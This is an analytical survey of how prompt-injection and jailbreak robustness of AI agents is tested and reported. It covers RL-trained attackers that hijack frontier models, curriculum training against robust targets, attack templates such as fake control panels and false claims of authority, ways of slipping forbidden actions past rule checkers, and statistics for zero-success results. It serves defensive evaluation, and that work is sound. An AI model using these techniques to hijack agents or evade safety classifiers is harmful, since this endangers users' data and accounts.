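Many of the models in these studies are now old, and AgentDojo's fixed attack fails completely against some newer ones. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that it never succeeded against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. Attackers that they trained with reinforcement learning did succeed, even though these were based on a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

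Training an attacker against a very robust model is difficult because it has nothing to learn from at first. The training method has the attacker write a group of K injections for the same case and compares the ones that worked with the ones that failed. If every injection fails, there is nothing to compare. If s is the chance that one injection works, and the injections are independent, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

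1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

With s = 0.1% and ten injections per group, for example, the attacker learns from only about one group in a hundred, and with s = 0 it learns from none. When Yin and colleagues trained attackers directly on the GPT-5.6 models with two existing methods, the attackers never succeeded.

They solved this by starting with an easier target. They trained the attacker on GPT-5-nano until it could occasionally hijack Luna, then on Luna until it could occasionally hijack Terra, and finally on Terra. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 560 injection cases, the resulting attacker hijacked Terra in 45.0% of cases within ten tries. An attacker that skipped Luna and went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra did so in only 1.6%.

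In the table, Luna and Terra each faced the attacker whose training had ended on that model. The other four models faced the Terra attacker, which had no earlier contact with them.

| Target | Benchmark | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, 1 try | Trained attacker, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AgentDojo | 0% | 41.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDojo | 0% | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | AgentDyn | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
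| Muse Spark 1.2 | AgentDyn | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | AgentDyn | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AgentDyn | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The trained attackers wrote a new injection for every try but got no feedback during the test, so they adapted only during training. Before the AgentDojo test, they had trained only on AgentDyn's coding tasks. Their single-try results are therefore a fair comparison with the fixed attack, which also had one try. All six models are equally safe against the fixed attack, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is about ten times as easy for the trained attacker to hijack as Gemini 3.6 Flash.

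### Jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears in jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or splitting it into pieces. Another used TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

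| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Fixed disguises, share of requests (at most) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| TAP, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% |

The first and last rows have different denominators. The study counts each disguise as a separate attempt, or 46,956 per model, but counts a whole TAP search as one. The middle row counts the disguises per request, as the study does for TAP. The disguises worked 80 times against Opus 4.8, so even if every success was on a different request, they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Measured this way, TAP's success rate was about eight times that of the disguises against Opus 4.8 and 23 times against Fable 5. The raw percentages give ratios of about 50 and 140.

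Feedback explains only part of TAP's advantage. About half of its successes against Fable 5 came in the first of three steps, when the attacker had learned little or nothing about the target. Much of the advantage must have come from having a language model write a new disguise to suit each request.

A later version of the study added Fable 5.1, which TAP broke on 8.8% of requests, a higher rate than for Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from the attacker, because Franco had switched to a newer attacker model in the meantime.

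### Objections to adaptive tests

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the target. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran, every team built its attacker on the same language model, yet the teams' success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points. Two attackers trained directly on GPT-5.6 never succeeded against either model, so a tester who used only those two would have reported no failures. A better training schedule then produced an attacker that succeeded against Luna 41.7% of the time.

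This is a good reason to distrust low scores, but not high ones. Low scores on a fixed set of attacks deserve even less trust, because the attacks don't adapt to the agent being tested.

Comparing two targets is harder, and here the critics have the better case. Nasr and colleagues say their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, because they used different methods and benchmarks for different ones. Using one attacker for every target helps, but it doesn't make the test equally hard for all of them. The Terra attacker hijacked Muse Spark 1.2 in 14.2% of tries and GPT-6 Luna in 21.4%, which makes Muse Spark look more robust. But after Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on Muse Spark, its success rate against that model rose to 61.9%. They didn't train it on GPT-6 Luna, so we don't know which model would better resist an attacker trained against it.

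A low score can also mean that a model refuses to engage at all. In Franco's study, Fable 5 answered only 56% of the adaptive and persuasive prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got an answer, the attacks succeeded against the two models at similar rates, 9.7% and 10.1%. Refusing to answer stops an attack but may also frustrate people with legitimate requests, so whether it should count in Fable 5's favor depends on the purpose of the test.

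Random variation is another problem. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost 25 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The totals also hide opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When attackers falsely claimed authority over a research paper's review, they fooled Gemini 26 times and never fooled Opus. These results are more useful than an overall ranking for choosing between the two models.

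The remaining objection is that these attackers have more access than real ones do. Ma and colleagues describe the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* as a valuable worst-case test, but one that assumes full knowledge of the defense. This is partly fair, because when attacking filters, the search received the filter's confidence score, which a real product would be unlikely to reveal. But most of the attacks didn't use the model's internals, and the search didn't always require information about the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, it got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with a full description.

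Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, because designs leak and attackers can experiment. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption and also leave attackers' computing power largely unrestricted. They argue that a defense doesn't offer real security if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. This standard makes sense for deciding whether a defense is sound, but less so for estimating how often real attacks will succeed, since most attackers won't go to that much trouble.

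Ma and colleagues tested a more limited attacker with realistic access. It doesn't know which defense the agent has, sees only whether each injection worked, and has to write one text that works across several possible user requests. On GPT-4o mini, it still raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the models differ as well as the attackers. The Terra attacker's transfer results best answer the objection about access, because an attacker that had never queried GPT-6 Luna hijacked it in nearly half the cases within ten tries.

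### Defenses that work by fixed rules

All the defenses in the table depend on a model noticing or ignoring an injection. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and to limit what the agent can do. Ordinary software checks each tool call against a set of rules. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, for example, the rules might let the agent read messages but not send any. The agent then couldn't send the invoice to an attacker, even if the newsletter persuaded the model to try.

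Nasr and colleagues left out one group of such defenses, which includes a system called CaMeL. These defenses set the agent's plan before it reads any outside data, so an injection can't add a forbidden step. In most of the chosen scenarios the attack was bound to fail, and searching for attacks would have wasted effort. Nasr and colleagues add that these defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

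Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, think the field trusts rule-based systems too readily. The developers of these systems have mostly reported results on fixed sets of attacks like AgentDojo's, as the developers of the 12 broken defenses had. To see whether a rule-based system would break too, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes this list and can extend it during the task. They tried to exploit this by presenting the attacker's action as a routine step that the list should allow.

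Without a defense, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the new one 2.6%. The new attack's low rate is limited evidence that Progent resists attackers who adapt, because Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template with the defense in mind and didn't revise it after failures. The agent was also a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in one of the three workplaces no injection succeeded even without Progent. The researchers acknowledge that the 2.6% may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defense.

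The search by Ma and colleagues is better evidence in Progent's favor. On GPT-4o mini, they tested five defenses that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks. Their attacker, which did revise its injections, made progress against four of them but none against Progent.

Rules can still have flaws that a fixed set of attacks won't reveal. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, wrote several versions of a rule checker and tried to get 33 variants of forbidden actions past each. The variants hid the real action, for instance by adding an extra recipient to a permitted email. A simple checker let through 18 of the 33, a more careful one let through 6, and one that tied permissions to the user's specific task let through 1.

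The researchers then simulated attacks on an agent with each checker. A single ordinary attack succeeded 15% of the time against both the simple checker and the careful one. An attacker who could try different variants over 25 attempts succeeded 85% of the time against the simple checker and 31% against the careful one. The checkers were real code, but the researchers assumed how often the agent would obey an injection, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The pattern is more believable, since a test without disguised recipients can't show which checker would catch one.

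Rule-based defenses therefore need adaptive tests, but these mostly don't need to search for persuasive wording. Testers can replace the model with a program that always attempts whatever the attacker wants, as Aljumaily and colleagues did in one of their simulations. This is harsher than any injection could be, and it focuses the test on the rules. With the strictest checker, the simulated attacker still caused some unauthorized action in 23% of cases, though never one the researchers classed as severe. It did so by misusing permitted actions, such as writing false information into a report the user had asked for.

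That shortcut doesn't cover a defense in which a language model writes the rules. Testers then have to attack that model as well, especially if it reads outside data. Choosing the rules before the agent sees an injection may not stop every adaptive attack. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a system that does this. When a language model selected the rules, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks had, and in none of the scenarios in the other three workplaces. The attacks may have succeeded because the model sometimes selected rules that were too loose.

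Some requests are hard to write safe rules for. If a user tells an agent to read an email and follow its instructions, the right action depends on text that an attacker may have written. A rule that blocked every instruction in the email would also block the user's request. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded much more often with open-ended requests like this than when the user had named the action.

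## When thousands of successful attacks are a few attacks reworded

A trained attacker like the one that hijacked GPT-5.6 can write thousands of working injections in a single run. Developers save them to train the next version of an agent, and testers can save them as a test set. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how useful such a collection is for training. In three of four comparisons between two existing attack tools, training on attacks from the tool that broke more tasks produced the weaker defense. The researchers suspect that this tool's thousands of attacks repeated a few tricks.

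### Nineteen tasks against eleven

He et al. ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published tools that train attackers with reinforcement learning, on 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts.

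The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks. They used three attacks: TAP, the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating turns in a chat. For each copy, they reported the most successful attack. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

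They repeated the comparison on Llama-8B and with a second way of retraining. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Imitation trains it to act as it did when the same task contained no injection. The table's last column is for PIPETTE-Red, a tool they built to look for more varied attacks.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
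|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The gap between 19 and 11 suggests a difference between the two copies but doesn't establish one. If the copies were equally vulnerable and each had faced its own random sample of 40 tasks, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. But both copies faced the same tasks, so the probability depends on which ones each failed, and the published totals don't show that. It is below 1% if the 19 include all of the 11, and about 20% if the two copies failed on entirely different tasks.

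The 40 tasks are also less varied than they look. They share 17 attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks have the same one, so the test has a mild form of the problem it investigates. He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

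The other three setups add little support. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly reports that the bigger collection led to a weaker defense in three of four tests, but one of those three differences is a single task. On Llama-8B the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those setups hardly test whether a bigger collection helps. Imitation also cut the share of ordinary tasks Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 16%, and an agent that weak can be hard to hijack simply because it fails at most tasks. ThePremaining two setups, both on Qwen3-4B, gave opposite results.

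The results for PIPETTE-Red are more convincing. Training on its attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four setups, with a total of 15 tasks hijacked out of 160, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. PIPETTE-Red also had the largest collection of attacks on both models, with 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But variety may not fully explain the result. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 tasks in each training step, while the other tools worked on four, so it returned to each task about three times as often.

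Damianakis and Psounis cite two results suggesting that the variety of attacks in safety training affects how well a model resists new ones. One team added a trained attacker's injections, which clustered on two templates, to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A study of jailbreaks held the number of training examples constant and found that models resisted new attacks better when the examples covered more techniques.

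### Why a search repeats itself

During training, the attacker earns the same reward for a working injection whether it uses a new trick or one that has already worked a thousand times, so repeating the old trick is safer.

The tools' developers knew about this problem. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that against a strong defense, an ordinary trained attacker copies the few injections that happened to work and soon stops exploring. They added a bonus for randomness in its choice of words, which applies when that randomness falls too low. If r is the attacker's current success rate and τ is a threshold, the weight of the bonus is

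β = β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − r) / τ

while r is below τ, and β_base afterwards. The pressure to vary is therefore strongest while the attacker is failing and weakest once it has found something that works. This makes sense for a tool meant to break a defense, but a varied collection needs pressure to move on after a success.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, tried four rewards for variety in the wording or meaning of attacks. Variety scores rose, but often because the attacker model had changed capital letters or added irrelevant text at the start. One attacker model learned to leave the goal unchanged and put the same kind of polite sentences around it. Wen and colleagues point out that anyone could then discard the trained model and reuse the sentences.

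Attackers can be both successful and varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, although an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. An extra reward for variety improved some attackers but made other training runs collapse. Researchers have been trying to generate attacks that are both successful and varied since at least 2024, when *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* included sample attacks alongside its scores because variety is hard to measure.

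### Sorting attacks by technique

To see past the wording, He and colleagues had a language model read each successful injection and explain how it redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A program turned each explanation into a vector x, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then looked for 32 basic vectors, d₁ to d₃₂, that could approximate every explanation:

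x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂,

with most of the weights γ equal to zero. Each basic vector stands for one technique, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. An injection can combine several.

For a new injection, the program picks the techniques with the largest weights, and another language model rates how completely they explain the injection. This rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the explainability score. A score near 1 means the collection already contains the techniques the new injection uses.

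He and colleagues rebuilt the list of techniques after every 25 training steps and checked how well it explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the tools had seen. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell slowly after the first 50 of 250 steps. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward of 1 minus the explainability score for each successful attack, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B.

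The downward drift in PISmith's score shows a flaw in the measure. A growing collection can't lose a technique it already contains, so the score must depend on something besides coverage. He and colleagues suggest that repeated tricks crowd out rare ones when the program builds its list. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgment, and that they haven't shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defenses. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, so a collection that scores low lacks that family's tricks but may still be varied.

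Damianakis and Psounis found a similar split with a different measure of coverage. They sorted successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B into a published list of 34 techniques. The trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* hijacked about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as their own tool, AutoPI, but its successes covered 21 techniques, while AutoPI's covered 31. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes included a claim of authority. The comparison may favor AutoPI because it writes its attacks from the same list. But AutoPI also had fewer successes, and so fewer chances to show different techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each tool, AutoPI still led, with an average of 22.9 techniques to 16.5.

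### Repetition by people

Human attackers, too, reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks from the 2026 competition and found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with minimal changes.

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
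| Formatted list of high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented modes of ethical behavior | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

A different person supplied each of the first four templates. The first worked in about half of the competition's 41 scenarios, so one participant's idea appears in the data as 63 successes. The benchmark's limit of nine attacks per model and scenario does little to restrict copies of such a template, because they are spread over many combinations of model and scenario. With 21 scenarios and 9 models, the limit would allow up to 1,701 copies.

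Still, the five templates account for only 117 attacks, at most 4.4% of the 2,679-attack benchmark. By this measure, the competition attacks are much more varied than this section's title suggests. But the search left out any group of near-copies confined to one or two scenarios, and it could not catch the same trick in substantially different words. Dziemian and colleagues labeled all 272,000 attempts by strategy, and in about half of them the attacker argued that the harmful action had a legitimate reason.

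### One patch can move the whole score

Suppose a test set has 3,000 attacks. Half are rewordings of one template, and the rest belong to 30 families of 50. The template and six of the smaller families work on the target, and the others fail. The attack success rate is (1,500 + 300) / 3,000, or 60%. The developer then trains the model to ignore the template, and the rate falls to 10%. An attacker who tries one rewording of the template and one attack from each family succeeds with 7 of 31 attempts before the training and 6 of 31 after it.

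With ρ = 0.9, the design effect for families of unequal size is about 698, so the 3,000 attacks carry about as much information as four independent ones. The same number of attacks from 31 families of equal size would carry as much as about 34 independent ones, so most of the loss comes from the one oversized family.

AgentDojo's default attack is a real and extreme case because it consists of a single text. It succeeded in 98 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, a score of 10.4%, and a developer could bring that score to zero by training the model to ignore that text. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which hijacked the same model in 84.1% of scenarios, might succeed almost as often after that training.

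### Ways of counting distinct attacks

The simplest way to count distinct attacks is to remove exact copies, which Dziemian and colleagues did by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text. This takes little computation, and anyone can repeat it and get the same answer. But an attack counts as new if a single character changes, so this method would count each of RL-Hammer's changes of capitalization as a separate attack. Dziemian and colleagues also compared texts only within the same model and scenario, so they counted an identical attack again when it was used on another model.

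Embedding similarity, which compares vectors computed from the texts, catches rewordings. Dziemian et al. used it to find their five templates, linking any two attacks with a similarity above 0.8. A different cutoff would have given different groups. Links can also form chains in which the first attack resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third have little in common. He et al. point out that names, addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison. Two attacks that use the same trick then look different because they have different goals.

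Damianakis and Psounis hid the attacker's goal before comparing texts, which should help, but the result still depended on the embedding model. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's attacks were about as varied as those of PIMiner, the strategy-library attacker, when measured with one model and less varied when measured with another.

Counting techniques comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but the count depends on how finely someone divides them. Dziemian and colleagues began with more than 150,000 strategy labels, grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters and ended with 27 strategies. Damianakis and Psounis divide their 34 techniques into 132 finer ones. A tester could therefore describe the same collection as broad or narrow by choosing finer or coarser categories. Language models also do most of the labeling, and their mistakes are harder to spot than duplicate texts.

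An average attempt in the competition used about four strategies, but the design effect assumes that every attack belongs to a single family. Dziemian and colleagues were unsure how to remove duplicates when one participant kept using the same strategy, so they left them in.

Technique labels can also group attacks that affect a model differently. For example, calling GPT-4o "Claude" roughly halved the effect of AgentDojo's default attack, though the trick was the same. Testers can check a label by running its attacks on several models. If the attacks nearly always succeed or fail together, counting them separately adds almost nothing; otherwise, the label is too broad. The result applies only to the models tested, because the next patch may stop some wordings of a trick but not others.

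## How to report results, with the example of zero successes in 720 attempts

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know more than the number of distinct techniques. A test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in July 2026 shows how much the other information can matter, even when the main result looks as simple as zero successes in 720 attempts.

Trajectory Labs attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with indirect injections in 72 scenarios and tried each scenario ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode. In this mode, the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action, while probes scan what it reads for injected instructions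 and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Codex's nearest equivalent is Auto-review.

| Model | Automatic review | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | On | 0 of 720 each | 0% |
| The same three models | Off | about 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

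Anthropic gives only percentages for the last three rows. We calculated the counts from those percentages and the 720 attempts per model, assuming that the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models.

The test was better than many. Outsiders ran it on scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The announcement states the number of scenarios and attempts, the software versions, and the model that the attacks were optimized against, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 is not among the models scored, so no target was tested with attacks optimized against it. A footnote notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

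The successes against GPT-5.6 Sol are a useful check on the attacks and the test software. If every model had scored zero, the attacks might all have been ineffective, or the software might have been broken.

### What zero successes can rule out

As before, n independent attempts with the same chance p of success all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

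p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

For 720 attempts, the limit is 0.4%. But ten tries at one scenario are not independent, because if the first fails, the next nine probably will too. In the browser tests that Anthropic reported in September 2026, attackers had ten tries in each of 110 environments and succeeded 29 times against Fable 5.1. Independent successes would have been spread over about 26 environments, but these came from only 10. In the July computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

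At the other extreme, a tester can count each scenario once. With n = 72, the limit is 4.1%, ten times higher. The best figure is probably between the two, but it depends on the correlation ρ between tries at the same scenario, which nobody can estimate from data that are all zeros. The 29 browser successes imply a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, depending on how they were spread over the 10 environments. If the Trajectory Labs attacks were correlated to the same degree, the limit would be between 1% and 3%.

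| What counts as one observation | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Each attempt, corrected for clustering as in the browser test | about 100 to 260 | 1–3% |
| Each scenario | 72 | 4.1% |
| Each technique, if the scenarios used only eight (invented) | 8 | 31% |

More tries at the same scenarios would not have helped much. With 100 tries per scenario, the first limit would fall to 0.04%, but the scenario limit would stay at 4.1%. Trajectory Labs would have needed 299 scenarios without a success to bring the scenario limit below 1%. Adding up the attempts on all three Claude models doesn't help either, because the models are related and faced the same 72 scenarios. A company that cares about one particular scenario has just ten tries as evidence, which rule out only success rates above 26%.

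All these limits assume that future attacks are random draws from the same pool as the ones in the set. The 720 failures put no limit on the success rate of a kind of attack not in the set. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a researcher's targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode later succeeded in three or four of five tries, depending on the variant. The 95% confidence intervals for those two success rates are 15–95% and 28–99%.

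The two results don't conflict, because Trajectory Labs measured how well attacks optimized on an older model carried over to newer ones, while the researcher was attacking this particular product. The researcher called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". By the researcher's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee. That is a much more modest claim than many readers would infer from a zero. When Opus 5 in auto mode earlier scored zero on 129 browser environments, The Decoder's headline suggested that the model might have solved the problem there. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was more careful and asked for "more independent confirmation" of the Trajectory Labs result.

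The zero is also weak evidence for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Chance could easily explain the difference between two successes in 2,160 attempts and none. Anthropic's July browser tests are much better evidence. In those tests, without safeguards and with extended thinking on, attacks hijacked both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in more than half of the environments. With auto mode on, they hijacked Opus 4.8 in one environment and Mythos 5 in none. So auto mode seems to be very good at stopping attacks that weren't designed to get past it. But in a separate test of a simpler task, it let through 116 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands.

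### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to interpret an attack success rate:

- The source models, and when the testers found the attacks. Attacks tend to work best on the model they came from and its relatives, and to become less effective as new models appear.
- How the testers selected the attacks, including how many candidates they tried and how often an attack had to succeed before they kept it. A set kept after single lucky successes is weaker than it looks.
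- The share of the set that came from each target. A high score may otherwise reflect only how long people spent attacking that model.
- The source-excluded score, next to the full one, or the score on attacks found on neither target when the report compares two source models.
- The rerun rate on the source model, which is the baseline for judging a transfer rate.
- The number of distinct techniques and how the testers counted them, since thousands of rewordings can stand or fall together.
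- The attempt budget, and whether the percentage is a share of attempts, attacks or scenarios.
- Confidence intervals that allow for clustering by scenario and by technique.
- The judge's error rates, measured separately on each target.
- Whether the developers had the attacks, or others from the same source, before they finished the model.
- Results for fixed and adaptive attacks side by side, with the search effort behind the adaptive ones: the attacker model, the number of tries, the feedback it received and the number of independent searches.
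- The exact versions and settings of the agent, including any filters.

Anthropic's announcement covers perhaps half of this list. The most useful missing number is the success rate on Opus 4.7. Zero successes against its successors is a big improvement if the attacks hijacked Opus 4.7 in most of the 72 scenarios, but if they hijacked it in only a handful, most of the test was easy from the start. The announcement also omits how many techniques the attacks used, how Trajectory Labs decided that an attack had succeeded, and any result for an attacker who adapted to the newer models.

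It also reports the share of attempts that succeeded but not the share of scenarios, which makes the comparison with Codex harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes with Auto-review could have come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42. If they came from 5, two equally robust agents would differ this much by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison without automatic review is more reliable because the 137 successes must have come from at least 14 scenarios, while the Claude models' two successes came from at most two. Anthropic's system cards give both shares for most of their tests.

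The kind of attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time when the attack could run over several turns of conversation. Reporting only the 4.3% figure would be accurate but badly misleading.

### Judge errors when the score is near zero

If testers know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the measured rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate α gives

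α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, a measured success rate of 5.83% corrects to 4.4%. In 720 attempts against a robust model, that 2% false positive rate produces about 14 false successes, which can outnumber the real ones.

When the measured rate is zero, the judge's only possible errors are missed successes. If it catches 80% of successes, the limits of 0.4% and 4.1% rise to about 0.5% and 5.1%. A tester who rereads 100 of the 720 transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes still can't rule out about 20 missed successes among the rest. It is better to reread all 720, or to have a program check whether the money moved or the file left the machine.

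### Which system took the test

Settings can change a score more than a new model does. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. The test used 40 coding scenarios, with thinking on and no injection-specific safeguards. The September figure for what looks like the same test was 2.68%, nearly five times as high.

The main change seems to be that Anthropic's general safety filters were on in September and rerouted 57% of Opus 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabeled some earlier runs as "without thinking", but that error doesn't affect these two figures.

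This also changes how to interpret Fable 5.1's poor result on the same test, where 9.3% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The weakness that Shade found in coding was therefore mostly a weakness of Opus 4.8, the older model. Users of the product are still exposed to it, but a report that gave only the name "Fable 5.1" and the percentage would lead researchers to look for the fault in the wrong model. The 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself aren't a fair sample, because they include only requests that the filters let through.

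### Who had the data

Auto mode's development shows a good way to share attacks without spoiling a test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier and withheld a second set. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on the second set. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

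Anthropic never had the second set, so this is decent evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks it had studied. Anthropic's overall figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, is less informative because it combines the two sets. Separate figures would show how much of the gain carried over to the second set.

### Fixed and adaptive results side by side

The September card has enough results to show why a report needs both. The fixed benchmark gives the chance of at least one success in 15 tries across coding, tool use and computer use. The Shade columns give the share of attempts that succeeded in the 40 coding scenarios, so the two sets of results can be compared only by how they rank the models.

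| Model | Fixed attacks | Earlier Shade attacker | Longer-trained Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% |

The models rank in a different order in each column. On the same scenarios, Opus 5 looks the most robust of the three against the earlier attacker and the least robust against the later one. Gray Swan had trained the later attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. A reader who knew only that "an adaptive attacker" had succeeded 2.7% of the time would not have known that more training could raise the rate above 90%.

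Anthropic calls the new attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, since Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used for scoring. That is a fair reason not to read 90.9% as a forecast, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact task and repeated failures may get them noticed. But it doesn't make the 2.7% more credible, because the earlier attacker had the same advantage.

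### Keeping a test current

Even a complete report describes only particular versions of an agent. The card for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, is dated September 22, less than ten weeks after the versions that Trajectory Labs tested. In the card, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but the 720 attempts are not evidence about Opus 5.5.

Regular competitions bring in new ideas from many people, and Gray Swan uses them to update its benchmark. The competitions take weeks, cost tens of thousands of dollars in prizes alone, and may not be ready when a model is. Anthropic was still setting up its live contest for Opus 5 when it published the model's card in July. The larger weakness is that, as with ART, scores from different competitions are comparable only if the organizers run some of the same models in each.

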